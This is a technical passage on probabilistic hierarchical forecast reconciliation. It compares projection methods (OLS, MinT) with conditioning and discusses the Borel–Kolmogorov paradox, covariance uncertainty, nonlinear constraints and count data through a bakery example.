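OLS, MinT and the optimised weights all move the possible outcomes of the base forecast onto the coherent subspace. *Conditioning* instead leaves the outcomes where they are, keeps only the coherent ones, and rescales their density so that it totals one. For example, the bakery's base distribution gives some density to both $(4, 5, 12)$ and $(4.5, 5.5, 10)$. Conditioning keeps the second but discards the first, which is impossible.

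### Slicing the base density

Let $A$ be the matrix that sums the bottom values $b$ into the upper ones, so that $(b, Ab)$ is a coherent vector. For the bakery, $A = (1 \;\; 1)$. Zambon, Azzimonti and Corani (2022), in *Efficient probabilistic reconciliation of forecasts for real-valued and count time series*, define the conditioned density of the bottom series as

$$
\tilde{f}(b) = \frac{\hat{f}(b, Ab)}{\int \hat{f}(x, Ax)\, dx} \;\propto\; \hat{f}(b, Ab).
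$$

If the bottom and upper base forecasts are independent, $\hat{f}(b, Ab)$ is the product of the bottom density at $b$ and the upper density at $Ab$. A pair of muffin values then has a high density if the pair is likely under the muffin forecasts and its sum is likely under the forecast of the total.

Projection adds up the base density along each line that it maps to a single point, while conditioning uses only the density where the line crosses the coherent plane. Outcomes off the plane therefore affect only the projected forecast. As Zambon, Azzimonti and Corani point out, conditioning also preserves relative probabilities on the plane, so a coherent triple with twice the base density of another still has twice the density after conditioning.

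None of the three base draws that we reconciled earlier adds up, so conditioning would discard all three. A larger sample would not help, because a draw from a continuous distribution has probability zero of lying exactly on the plane. In practice, one draws only the bottom values and weights each draw by the density of the upper forecast at the sum of those values.

### Agreement with MinT for normal forecasts

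With the bakery's normal base forecasts, the conditioned density is proportional to $e^{-q/2}$, where

$$
q = (b_1 - 4)^2 + (b_2 - 5)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}(b_1 + b_2 - 12)^2 .
$$

Writing $u = b_1 - 4.5$ and $v = b_2 - 5.5$ turns this into

$$
q = u^2 + v^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}(u + v)^2 + \tfrac{3}{2}.
$$

Rescaling removes the constant and leaves exactly the density that MinT gave, with means $(4.5, 5.5, 10)$ and a variance of $4/3$ for the total.

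To see why MinT and conditioning give the same distribution, let $D = Y_3 - Y_1 - Y_2$ be the discrepancy in a draw from the base distribution. MinT replaces $Y_1$ by $Y_1 + D/6$ and $Y_2$ by $Y_2 + D/6$, and both of these have zero covariance with $D$. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so conditioning on $D = 0$ doesn't change the distribution of the adjusted values. When $D = 0$, the adjusted values equal $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, so the distribution of $(Y_1, Y_2)$ given $D = 0$ is the one MinT produces. OLS adds $D/3$ instead, which leaves each adjusted value with a covariance of 1 with $D$, so it doesn't agree with conditioning here.

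### Bayes' rule and the Kalman filter

Conditioning entered the field as an application of Bayes' rule. Corani, Azzimonti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Reconciliation of Hierarchical Forecast via Bayes' Rule*, take the bottom forecasts as a prior distribution and update it with the upper forecasts. They treat an upper forecast as a noisy measurement of the sum of the future bottom values. In the bakery, the prior mean of the total is 9 with variance 2, and the measurement is 12 with noise variance 4. The update gives

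$$
\tilde{b}_1 = 4 + \frac{1}{1 + 1 + 4}(12 - 9) = 4.5, \qquad \tilde{b}_2 = 5 + \frac{1}{1 + 1 + 4}(12 - 9) = 5.5 .
$$

The new total is a weighted average of the two estimates of it, $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 9 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 12 = 10$, with more weight on the one with the smaller variance. The new blueberry forecast is a weighted average of the original forecast, 4, and the forecast of the total minus the chocolate chip forecast, $12 - 5 = 7$, with weights $5/6$ and $1/6$. If the forecast of the total had no error, both weights would be $1/2$ and the muffin forecasts would sum to exactly 12.

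Corani and colleagues noticed that this is the update step of the *Kalman filter*, the standard method for tracking a changing quantity, such as the position of a vehicle, from noisy measurements. The filter predicts the quantity, compares the prediction with a new measurement, and corrects the prediction by a fraction of the difference. Forecasters can borrow from the many variants of the filter that engineers have studied. In *Does it add up?*, for instance, Blagov and Krause (2026) build reconciliation into a Gaussian state-space model, the type of model on which the Kalman filter operates, for hierarchical macroeconomic data.

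*Properties of the reconciled distributions for Gaussian and count forecasts* (Zambon, Agosto and colleagues, 2023) proves that, in the normal case, conditioning never increases the variance of any series, however incoherent the base forecasts are. The bakery's total has a variance of $4/3$ after reconciliation whether its base forecast was 12 or 30. A gap of 21 kilograms, when the typical gap is about 2.4, is strong evidence that one of the models is wrong, yet it does not increase the reconciled variance.

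### Where the two routes part

When the base forecasts aren't normal, zero covariance no longer implies independence, and conditioning and projection can give very different answers. Suppose there may be a street festival next week, and the model for the total gives equal probability to an ordinary week, with a mean of 9 kilograms, and a festival week, with a mean of 15, each with a variance of 1. The overall mean is still 12, and the muffin forecasts are the same as before.

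| Method | Probability that $Y_3 > 12$ |
|---|---|
| OLS | 0.44 |
| MinT | 0.03 |
| Conditioning | 0.002 |

OLS moves the festival outcomes to totals of around 13 and leaves their probability at 0.5. MinT uses only the variance of the total, which is now 10, and gives the whole forecast little weight. Conditioning compares both scenarios with the muffin forecasts, which favor an ordinary week over a festival week by a factor of about 400, so the probability of a festival falls from 0.5 to about 0.0025.

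Whether that is sensible depends on the tails of the muffin forecasts. If the baker has good reason to think that the two kinds together will almost never need 15 kilograms, the festival forecast must be mistaken. But if the muffin models don't account for festivals, conditioning discards the only forecast that does. Forecasters know least about the tails of their distributions, so this sensitivity is a weakness. It arises because conditioning uses the whole shape of the forecasts, not just their means and variances, which is an advantage when the forecasts are reliable.

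### Counting the same evidence twice

The models for the upper and bottom series all learn from the same data, because the history of the total is the sum of the histories of the bottom series. The upper forecast is therefore not fresh evidence when Bayes' rule is applied. The models also tend to fail to predict the same events. Corani and colleagues give the example of a special event that drives most series upwards, so that the bottom values turn out high when the upper forecast is too low. Zambon, Azzimonti and Corani nevertheless assume independent base forecasts in their sampling algorithm, and note that work on temporal hierarchies commonly does the same.

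In the earlier example, the error in the total is the two muffin errors plus independent noise, so bottom-up is the right answer. A baker who assumes independence gets $(4.5, 5.5, 10)$, with a stated variance of 1.33 for the total. The actual error variance is 2.22, so a nominal 95% interval would contain the outcome only about 87% of the time.

For normal forecasts, including the covariances between bottom and upper errors solves this and gives full MinT again. Corani and colleagues compared this correlated version with the independent one. On simulated hierarchies, the independent version was slightly better with 50 past observations and slightly worse with 1,000, presumably because the extra covariances are hard to estimate from short series. On 555 monthly series of Australian tourism, the correlated version's energy scores were 2% to 5% lower, under both forecasting methods and both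 assumptions about how the variance grows with the horizon. Results for Australian infant mortality were mixed, and with ARIMA base forecasts neither version beat bottom-up on average. Corani and colleagues recommend the correlated version by default and the independent one for small samples.

Conditioning is harder outside the normal case because the conditioned density requires the joint base density at coherent points, which separate forecasts don't provide.

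### A constraint of probability zero

The elementary definition of conditional probability divides by the probability of the condition. Since the coherent subspace has probability zero, this definition would divide zero by zero. Zambon, Azzimonti and Corani acknowledge this and derive their formula in another way. They define the variable $Z = Y_3 - Y_1 - Y_2$, find the joint density of $(Y_1, Y_2, Z)$, and set $Z = 0$. Since $y_3 = b_1 + b_2 + z$, and a small change in $z$ changes $y_3$ by the same amount, the joint density is

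$$
f_{Y_1, Y_2, Z}(b_1, b_2, z) = \hat{f}(b_1, b_2, b_1 + b_2 + z).
$$

At $z = 0$ this is $\hat{f}(b, Ab)$, as required.

The same constraint can be written as a ratio, $R = Y_3/(Y_1 + Y_2) = 1$. Now $y_3 = r(b_1 + b_2)$, and a small change in $r$ changes $y_3$ by $b_1 + b_2$ times as much. The joint density picks up that factor:

$$
f_{Y_1, Y_2, R}(b_1, b_2, r) = \hat{f}(b_1, b_2, r(b_1 + b_2))\, |b_1 + b_2| .
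$$

Setting $r = 1$ gives $\hat{f}(b, Ab)\,|b_1 + b_2|$. The answer is different even though the base forecast and the set of coherent outcomes are the same (except where the total is zero), which is known as the *Borel–Kolmogorov paradox*.

Allowing a small tolerance helps explain why conditioning on the difference and conditioning on the ratio give different results. Requiring the difference to be within 0.1 kilograms of zero keeps a band of equal width all along the plane. Requiring the ratio to be within 1% of one keeps a band that extends 0.05 kilograms to either side when the muffins need 5 kilograms and 0.1 kilograms when they need 10. The second band therefore gives relatively more weight to large totals, and this remains true as both bands shrink to zero width.

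For the bakery, the effect is small. Using the ratio raises the mean total from 10 to 10.13 and the probability of running out from 0.042 to 0.052. The factor hardly varies when the total is many standard deviations from zero, but near zero it can reverse the conclusion. Trésor and Lukashchuk (2025), in *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*, condition two independent standard normal variables on being equal. The most likely common value is 0 if the condition is written as a difference of zero, but the density at 0 vanishes if it is written as a ratio of one. A hierarchy with a net series, such as battery output in the electricity data, could easily have totals near zero.

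*The lion in the attic* (Bungert and Wacker, 2020) shows that suitable ways of rewriting the constraint can produce almost any conditional distribution. In the bakery example, multiplying $Z$ by a function $h(b)$ that is never zero divides the conditioned density by $|h(b)|$.

Rewriting the constraints linearly doesn't change the conditional distribution, because it only multiplies the density by a constant, which the rescaling removes. If the baker measures in grams, $Z$ becomes $1000Z$ and the density is divided by 1000. Solving the constraint for $Y_1$ instead of $Y_3$ only changes the sign of $Z$. In a larger hierarchy, $Z$ is a vector with one entry for each constraint. Replacing the constraints by independent linear combinations of them multiplies $Z$ by an invertible matrix $K$, which divides the density by $|\det K|$ for all $b$. Bungert and Wacker give a more general criterion for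 a single constraint. If the gradient of the constraint function has constant length on the set, the bands around the set have constant width and the result depends only on the geometry of the space.

There is some disagreement about how seriously to take the paradox. *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* (2026) argues that it arises only when one conditions on a bare event, and that conditioning on the value of a random variable avoids it. This is correct once someone has chosen the variable $Z$, but nobody observes $Z$. A summing constraint only specifies a set of possible outcomes, and the forecaster chooses the variable.

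Borel's answer seems more useful here. According to *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), Kolmogorov concluded that one cannot condition on an isolated hypothesis of probability zero, while Borel demanded a description of the measurement realistic enough to give events positive probability. If the bakery weighs its flour to the nearest 10 grams, the recorded figures can disagree by a few grams whether the total is large or small, which supports conditioning on the difference rather than the ratio.

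On the Bayesian reading, the baker conditions on the forecast of 12 kilograms, which she does observe. But she still has to choose whether to treat the error in that forecast as a number of kilograms or a percentage of the total.

### An uncertain covariance matrix

The Bayesian model mentioned in the previous section, called t-Rec, allows for errors in the estimated covariance matrix. In *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation*, Carrara, Azzimonti and colleagues (2025) give the matrix a prior distribution based on the errors of simple forecasts, such as repeating the last observation or last year's value for the same season. They then update the prior with the past errors of the base models. Averaging over the possible matrices turns the normal base forecast into a multivariate $t$, and conditioning on the constraints gives another multivariate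 $t$ in closed form.

With a multivariate $t$, the width of the conditioned forecast depends on how incoherent the base forecast is. In the bakery example, a $t$ base forecast with the same centre and scale matrix but five degrees of freedom has fairly heavy tails. The table gives the variance of the reconciled total under this forecast when the base forecast of the total is 9, 12 or 30.

| Base forecast of the total | Gap | Projection (MinT weights) | Conditioning |
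|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 21 | 2.2 | 26.2 |

The means agree in every row. Under a multivariate $t$, a large discrepancy suggests that the errors are generally larger than expected, so conditioning widens the forecast, while projection does not use this information.

Carrara and colleagues tested the method on monthly overnight stays in the 26 Swiss cantons and on two datasets of Australian domestic tourism, one monthly with 105 series and one quarterly with 84. They fitted the models to a window of past data and forecast one step ahead, repeating this 100 times for the monthly datasets and 30 to 65 times for the quarterly one. The point forecasts were about as accurate as MinT's, but the prediction intervals were better. In the Swiss data, the 95% intervals contained the outcome 88% of the time, compared with 83% for MinT. The next table gives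 the Australian results for 95% intervals, with widths relative to the base forecasts.

| Data | Observations in window | Coverage, MinT | Coverage, t-Rec | Width, MinT | Width, t-Rec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 55 | 88% | 91% | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Monthly | 110 | 91% | 93% | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Quarterly | 25 | 86% | 91% | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Quarterly | 40 | 87% | 92% | 0.96 | 1.13 |

The intervals still cover less than 95% of outcomes, so uncertainty about the covariance matrix explains only part of MinT's overconfidence. It does explain the improvement, because when Carrara and colleagues replaced the distribution of matrices with its single most likely value, the intervals became too narrow again and the probabilistic scores were the worst of all the variants they tried. In simulations of a three-series hierarchy, t-Rec's advantage was greatest for very short histories. With five observations,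 MinT's 95% intervals scored 14% worse than the unreconciled ones and t-Rec's scored 11% better. With 55 observations, MinT's scored 1% better than the unreconciled ones and t-Rec's 4% better.

### Nonlinear constraints

*Nonlinear Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation* compares projection with conditioning when the coherent outcomes form a curved surface. The paper divides the series into free series and constrained series, which are functions of the free ones. For example, a canton's number of immigrants and its foreign population could be free, and the immigration rate, which is their ratio, would be constrained. As in the linear case, conditioning evaluates the base density on the surface, but the result is rarely a standard distribution, even if the base forecasts are normal.

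The paper therefore approximates it with the *unscented Kalman filter*:

1. Choose a few points that have the same mean and covariance as the forecast of the free series. With $m$ free series this takes $2m + 1$ points.
2. Calculate the constrained series at each point, and fit a joint normal distribution to the results.
3. Correct the free series by the usual Kalman update, with the base forecasts of the constrained series as the measurements.
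4. Draw free values from the corrected normal distribution and calculate the constrained series from them.

The synthetic tests used two free series, $B_1$ and $B_2$, and a third series constrained to equal $B_1^2 + B_2^2$ (a paraboloid), $B_1^2 - B_2^2$ (a saddle) or $\sin B_1 + \cos B_2$ (ripples). The Swiss data were annual immigration and citizenship rates for the cantons and the country, with 30 forecasts from 12-year windows. The Australian data were quarterly tourist numbers for eight states and each state's share of the national total, with 40 forecasts. The table shows the CRPS relative to the base forecasts; lower is better.

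| Method | Paraboloid | Saddle | Ripples | Swiss immigration | Swiss citizenship | Australian tourism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 1.02 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Projection, OLS | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.21 | 1.36 | 1.09 |
| Projection, WLS | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| Projection, full covariance | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Conditioning | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

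Conditioning has the lowest score in every column, though often by a small margin. It was significantly better than all the other methods only for Swiss immigration. For citizenship, it was not significantly different from projection with the full covariance matrix, and for Australian tourism it was significantly better only than OLS. OLS does badly on the real data because it gives an error of one person the same weight as an error of one unit in a rate.

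The difference in speed is much clearer. Projection has to find the nearest point on the surface for each draw, which took 2.5 to 5.2 seconds for 1,000 draws on the real datasets. The filter took less than a tenth of a second.

The filter treats the free and constrained forecasts as independent and all distributions as normal, so these results don't show that exact conditioning beats projection. For example, if the constraint is the parabola $z_2 = z_1^2$, the forecast of $z_1$ is centred on zero and a precise forecast puts $z_2$ near 0.25, exact conditioning gives two peaks, near $-0.5$ and $0.5$. In the filter, the covariance between $z_1$ and its square is zero by symmetry, so the forecast of $z_2$ has no effect. The filter's advantage also disappeared in tests with more free series and still only one constraint. With 50 free series on the paraboloid, its energy score was 3% worse than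 that of the base forecasts.

On a curved surface, the conditioned density again depends on how the constraint is written, and also on which series are free. If the immigrants $I$ and the population $P$ are free, the conditioned density is the base density at $(I, P, I/P)$. If the population and the rate $r$ are free, and $I = rP$, the same calculation gives that density divided by $P$. Dividing by $P$ doubles the density of a coherent outcome with a population of 100,000 relative to one with 200,000. This hardly matters for a canton whose population is predictable to within a few percent, but it could matter for a small group whose numbers are very uncertain.

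## Coherence for integer-valued series, and why projection fails there

Projection and conditioning, as described so far, treat the series as continuous, but many hierarchies consist of counts. A bakery can't sell 4.5 cakes, for example, and the most detailed counts are often only 0 or 1. Comiskey (2026), in *Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series*, considers count hierarchies less well understood than continuous ones. Methods built for unrestricted real numbers can produce draws outside the possible range of the data.

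Suppose the bakery also makes two kinds of cake to order, and can bake at most one of each kind a week. Let $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ be next week's orders for blueberry and chocolate cake, and $Y_3$ their total. In the base forecasts, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The base forecast of the total assigns probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 to 0, 1 and 2 orders. (The numbers come from an example in *Probabilistic Reconciliation of Count Time Series*, where the bottom series are two half-years.) The two cake forecasts imply a 0.25 probability of a week without orders, but the forecast of the total gives 0.5.

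### The complete domain and the coherent domain

Zhang and colleagues let each series take integer values from 0 up to some maximum. The *complete domain* contains every combination of these values and replaces the space of all real vectors. The *coherent domain* contains the combinations that satisfy the summing constraints and replaces the coherent subspace.

For the cakes, the complete domain has $2 \times 2 \times 3 = 12$ points. The table shows the probability of each point if we multiply the three base forecasts, with the coherent points in bold.

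| $(Y_1, Y_2)$ | $Y_3 = 0$ | $Y_3 = 1$ | $Y_3 = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | **0.125** | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| (0, 1) | 0.125 | **0.05** | 0.075 |
| (1, 0) | 0.125 | **0.05** | 0.075 |
| (1, 1) | 0.125 | 0.05 | **0.075** |

Each row has exactly one coherent point, because the bottom values determine the total. The coherent domain is therefore $(0,0,0)$, $(0,1,1)$, $(1,0,1)$ and $(1,1,2)$. If a shop sells at most one unit of a product a day, the complete domain for the seven daily series and the weekly total has 1,024 points, of which 128 are coherent.

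A finite range requires an upper limit, which many count models lack. The Poisson distribution, for example, gives some probability to every non-negative integer. In their simulation of weekly totals, Zhang and colleagues assign all the probability of 7 or more to 7. *Probabilistic Reconciliation of Count Time Series* sets no limit, so its set of coherent vectors is infinite.

A distribution has *discrete coherence* if

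$$
\Pr(Y = y) = 0 \quad \text{for every incoherent point } y .
$$

(The sentence that introduces this formula in the paper by Zhang and colleagues says "coherent points" by mistake.) *Probabilistic Reconciliation of Count Time Series* starts from the bottom series instead. If $p$ is their joint distribution and $A$ is the matrix that sums them into the upper series, the coherent distribution $\breve{p}$ is

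$$
\breve{p}(b, Ab) = p(b).
$$

The two definitions agree. If incoherent points have probability zero, a combination of bottom values can occur only together with its own sums, so the combination has the same probability with or without them. The continuous formula needed a factor of $\sqrt{3}$ for the area of the plane, but this one doesn't because individual points now have probabilities.

Under independence, the four coherent points have 30% of the probability and the eight impossible ones have 70%. Even if the forecast of the total matched the distribution of the sum exactly, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the coherent points would have only 37.5%. Independent forecasts can be coherent only if they are certain. If $Y_3$ always equals $Y_1 + Y_2$ and is also independent of them, it can't vary, and two independent variables with a constant sum can't vary either.

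### Isolated points on a plane

The coherent integer points do not form a linear subspace. A linear subspace contains every multiple of its elements, but half of the coherent vector $(0, 1, 1)$ is $(0, 0.5, 0.5)$, which is not a vector of counts, and multiplying by $-1$ gives negative orders. With an upper limit, even sums can fail, since $(1, 0, 1) + (1, 1, 2) = (2, 1, 3)$ contains two blueberry cakes, which exceeds the limit.

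The values that the integer-valued series can take together are isolated points on the plane $Y_3 = Y_1 + Y_2$, the coherent subspace of the continuous theory. A distribution can therefore be coherent in the continuous sense, with all its probability on the plane, while giving most of that probability to values that can't occur.

### Another meaning of "coherent"

The literature on single count series uses "coherent forecasting" in a different sense. In *Evaluating Approximate Point Forecasting of Count Processes*, Homburg, Weiß and colleagues (2019) apply the term to methods that only produce forecasts in the non-negative integers, so a mean forecast of 2.7 customers is not coherent even though there are no series to add up. According to *Coherent forecasting of NoGeAR(1) model* (2024), Freeland and McCabe proposed using the median or the mode instead in 2004, since both are values the series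 can take.

The two meanings can conflict. Suppose the true probability of an order is 0.4 for each kind of cake, and the orders are independent. The means are $(0.4, 0.4, 0.8)$, which add up but are not integers. The probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 orders in total are 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16, so the medians and the separate modes are both $(0, 0, 1)$. These values are integers but don't add up, even though the distribution is coherent. The most likely combination of all three values, $(0, 0, 0)$, satisfies both meanings, but its probability is only 0.36.

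In what follows, "coherent" keeps its meaning from the reconciliation literature.

### What OLS does to counts

OLS adds a third of the discrepancy $d = Y_3 - Y_1 - Y_2$ to each bottom value. Of the 12 points in the complete domain, it leaves the four coherent ones unchanged and moves the other eight as follows.

| Base point | Probability | After OLS |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.125 | (−1/3, 2/3, 1/3) |
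| (1, 0, 0) | 0.125 | (2/3, −1/3, 1/3) |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.125 | (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.05 | (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.05 | (2/3, 2/3, 4/3) |
| (0, 0, 2) | 0.075 | (2/3, 2/3, 4/3) |
| (0, 1, 2) | 0.075 | (1/3, 4/3, 5/3) |
| (1, 0, 2) | 0.075 | (4/3, 1/3, 5/3) |

All the reconciled vectors add up, but 70% of the probability is still on impossible values. The forecast contains a negative number of cakes with probability 0.25 and more than one cake of the same kind with probability 0.15.

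These errors affect decisions. OLS maps only the point $(0, 0, 0)$ to a total of exactly zero, so the reconciled probability of a week without orders is 0.125. The two original forecasts gave 0.25 and 0.5, and a reasonable compromise would lie between them. MinT has the same problem. The base variances are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.76, so MinT adds $0.25/1.26 \approx 0.198$ of the discrepancy to each bottom value, which again moves all eight incoherent points to fractional values.

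Top-down forecasting fails as well. If the bakery's past shares are 0.4 and 0.6, a total of one order becomes 0.4 of a blueberry cake and 0.6 of a chocolate one.

### Rounding and cutting off

Rounding each reconciled value separately gives integers but can undo the reconciliation. In a busier season, suppose the base forecasts are 4 and 5 orders for the two kinds and 11 in total. OLS gives $(4.67, 5.67, 10.33)$, which rounds to $(5, 6, 10)$. These forecasts are incoherent because $5 + 6 = 11$, not 10.

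Rounding helps even less with the original cake forecasts. All eight incoherent points in the table are still incoherent after OLS and rounding, and six of them round back to their original values. For example, $(0, 1, 0)$ becomes $(-1/3, 2/3, 1/3)$, which rounds to $(0, 1, 0)$.

Rounding only the bottom values and then summing them guarantees coherence. In the cake example this gives a sensible answer, with a probability of 0.30 for a week without orders, but the method gets worse as the hierarchy grows. With $m$ bottom series and one total, OLS adds $d/(m+1)$ to each bottom value, so if the discrepancy $d$ is smaller than $(m+1)/2$, every bottom value rounds back to what it was. For seven days and a weekly total, a discrepancy of 3 adds only 0.375 to each day. The rounded result is then the bottom-up forecast, and the forecast of the total has no effect.

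Rounding mean forecasts at the bottom level can also produce large errors in the sums. If a hundred products each have a mean of 0.4 sales a day, the rounded forecasts sum to zero, although the shop's expected total is 40.

Negative values invite a similar repair, which is to cut off the part of each distribution below zero. *Probabilistic Reconciliation of Count Time Series* tests this on monthly counts that add up over periods of two months to a year. The method reconciles normal forecasts, truncates the monthly distributions at zero and sums them by simulation. For sales of car parts, its ranked probability score, a version of the CRPS for counts, was worse than that of the untruncated normal forecasts. The difference was about 6% for single months and 36% for years. (These percentages divide the difference between two scores by their average.)

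Truncation raises the mean of every bottom series, and the increases add up, which probably explains why the annual forecasts were affected most. A normal forecast with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 has a mean of about 1.01 after truncation at zero. Over twelve months, the expected total rises from 6 to about 12.

### Projections that keep integers

A different projection might avoid fractions. We can write the general projection from the discussion of point forecasts as $G = (I \;\; 0) + k\,(1, 1, -1)$, where the column $k$ has entries $k_1 = -w_1$ and $k_2 = -w_2$.

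Applying $G$ to $(0, 0, 1)$ gives the bottom values $-k_1$ and $-k_2$. These are integers only if $k_1$ and $k_2$ are, and in that case $G$ maps every integer vector to integers. A projection that keeps integer forecasts integer must therefore change each bottom value by an integer multiple of the discrepancy.

| $(k_1, k_2)$ | Series left unchanged | (4, 5, 11) becomes | (0, 1, 0) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
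| (0, 0) | $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ (bottom-up) | (4, 5, 9) | (0, 1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | $Y_2$ and $Y_3$ | (6, 5, 11) | (−1, 1, 0) |
| (0, −1) | $Y_1$ and $Y_3$ | (4, 7, 11) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | none | (6, 7, 13) | (−1, 0, −1) |

The first three projections each adjust one series by the whole discrepancy. The last one overshoots, since its total of 13 is above both the forecast total of 11 and the bottom sum of 9. None of them can share the discrepancy between the series, which is what OLS and MinT were designed to do.

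All of these projections except bottom-up can produce negative values. If $k_1$ is positive, the point $(0, 0, 1)$ gives a negative first value, and if $k_1$ is negative, $(0, 1, 0)$ does. The same argument applies to $k_2$ and the second value, with $(1, 0, 0)$ in place of $(0, 1, 0)$. Bottom-up is therefore the only projection that turns every vector of counts into counts, and it ignores the forecast of the total.

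This argument doesn't require $k_1$ and $k_2$ to be integers, so it also applies to OLS and MinT. Both could produce negative values in the flour example too, but this hardly mattered with means of 4 and 5 kilograms and a standard deviation of 1. With orders of 0 or 1, OLS moves a quarter of the base probability to a negative value.

### No unique nearest point

OLS moves a forecast to the nearest point on the plane. For counts, we could look for the nearest point in the coherent domain, which would guarantee valid integers. But the points in this domain are isolated, so two of them can be equally near to a forecast, which never happens on a plane. Zhang and colleagues measure distance by adding up the absolute changes in all the series, and give the example of $(0, 1, 0)$, which is one unit away from both $(0, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$.

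None of the eight incoherent points in this example has a unique nearest coherent point. If the discrepancy is one unit, changing any one of the three series by one removes it, unless the change would take that series outside its allowed range. Four of the incoherent points have two nearest coherent points, and two have three. For $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 2)$, all four coherent points are equally near.

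The forecast depends heavily on how we break these ties. The point $(0, 0, 0)$ is one of the nearest coherent points to five incoherent points, which together have probability 0.5. Depending on how we assign that probability, the chance of a week without orders can be anything from 0.125 to 0.625. This range includes both original forecasts, so the nearest-point rule does not settle their disagreement.

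The guarantee that OLS never increases the squared error also fails here. If a forecaster predicts $(0, 1, 0)$ and the outcome is $(0, 1, 1)$, the squared error is 1. Moving the forecast to $(0, 0, 0)$, one of its two nearest coherent points, raises the error to 2. The guarantee depends on an adjustment perpendicular to the plane, and moves between integer points usually aren't perpendicular to it.

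*Automobile demand forecasting* uses a nearest-point method for car sales, where manufacturers need whole numbers for production and orders. It finds the closest coherent vector of non-negative integers by mixed-integer linear programming, with a weight for each series that sets the penalty for changing its forecast by one unit. If the base forecasts are $(4, 5, 11)$ and the weights are equal, six coherent vectors are equally close, from $(4, 5, 9)$ to $(4, 7, 11)$. Unequal weights can break such ties, but often in an unattractive way. In this example, they put the whole two-unit change on the series with the smallest weight. The method also produces only a point forecast.

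### Why gradient descent stops working

Panagiotelis and colleagues optimised the weights by gradient descent, which takes many small steps. Such steps are impossible among projections that map integers to integers, because $k_1$ and $k_2$ can change only by whole numbers.

Rounding the bottom values after an ordinary projection doesn't help, because a gradient-based algorithm then can't optimize the weights. A slight change in the weights usually leaves all the rounded values the same, so the gradient of the score is zero. When a value does cross a rounding boundary, the score jumps and has no gradient at that point.

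Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that the subspace, the linear map and the gradient-based search all fail for discrete data. The definition of reconciliation as a push-forward is more robust because it allows nonlinear maps, such as rounding the bottom values and summing them. *Probabilistic Reconciliation of Count Time Series* adopts a broader definition that accepts any transformation of the base distribution whose result is coherent and defined on counts. A method can then change the probabilities of the coherent points directly, without moving any values.

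### Fractional means are legitimate

The mean of a count doesn't have to be an integer, so projection remains a reasonable method for mean forecasts. The base means for the cakes are $(0.5, 0.5, 0.8)$, and OLS turns them into approximately $(0.433, 0.433, 0.867)$. Blueberry orders can average 0.433 a week over many weeks, even though each week's count is an integer. These means are enough for the baker to estimate how much flour the cakes will need over a year.

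As with the shop's daily sales, they don't determine the probability of a week without orders, which can be anywhere from 0.133 to 0.567 depending on how often the two kinds sell in the same week.

The OLS guarantee for squared error also holds for unrounded point forecasts, because every possible outcome still lies on the plane. Projection still preserves unbiasedness. If orders follow a Poisson distribution with a constant mean, the average of past counts is an unbiased estimate of that mean and is never negative. This contradicts Comiskey, who doubts that unbiased base forecasts are available here on the grounds that a non-negative quantity has no unbiased estimator. But a projected mean can be negative, which is impossible for a count, and replacing negative forecasts with zero after reconciliation introduces a bias.

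### How large is large enough?

If the bakery sold thousands of cakes a week, a third of a cake would make no difference. For ordinary forecasting, the textbook section *12.2 Time series of counts* gives the rule of thumb that treating counts as continuous has no noticeable effect if the smallest count is at least 100.

The table shows how the problem shrinks by comparing a Poisson distribution with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. It lists the largest possible rounding error, half a unit, as a share of the standard deviation; the probability that the normal distribution gives to negative values; and the skewness of the Poisson distribution (a normal distribution has zero skewness).

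| Mean count | Half a unit / standard deviation | Normal probability below zero | Poisson skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 24% | 1.41 |
| 1 | 50% | 16% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 22% | 1.3% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 16% | 0.08% | 0.32 |
| 100 | 5% | practically 0 | 0.10 |

Negative values have almost disappeared at a mean of 10, but the rounding error and the skewness shrink much more slowly, in proportion to one over the square root of the mean. The threshold therefore depends on which feature of the distribution matters.

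Homburg and colleagues studied this for single series. In their basic model, each unit counted in one period has a fixed probability of remaining in the next, and new units arrive according to a Poisson distribution. They approximated this process by a normal autoregression, rounded its forecasts up to integers, and compared its errors with the true model's. For means between 1 and 5 and a strong autocorrelation of 0.8, the approximation's median forecast had a mean absolute error 1.5 to 3 times that of the true model, and the error was still noticeably larger at a mean of about 10.

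The approximation improved more slowly in the tail. For means up to 10, the approximate 95% quantile was usually too high, which would lead a shop to hold too much stock. For counts with a variance well above their mean, the quantile could be too low.

In another of their models, which has trend and seasonality, the normal approximation raised the error of the median forecast by 10% to 20% with a baseline mean of about 1.6 and 250 past observations, but by only 2% to 8% with a baseline of about 7.4. The quantile forecasts did not improve in the same way. At the higher baseline, the average amount by which outcomes exceeded the 95% quantile was still between 14% below and 69% above its correct value. Homburg and colleagues recommend count models for all quantile forecasts when the mean is 10 or less, and for median forecasts too unless the autocorrelation is low.

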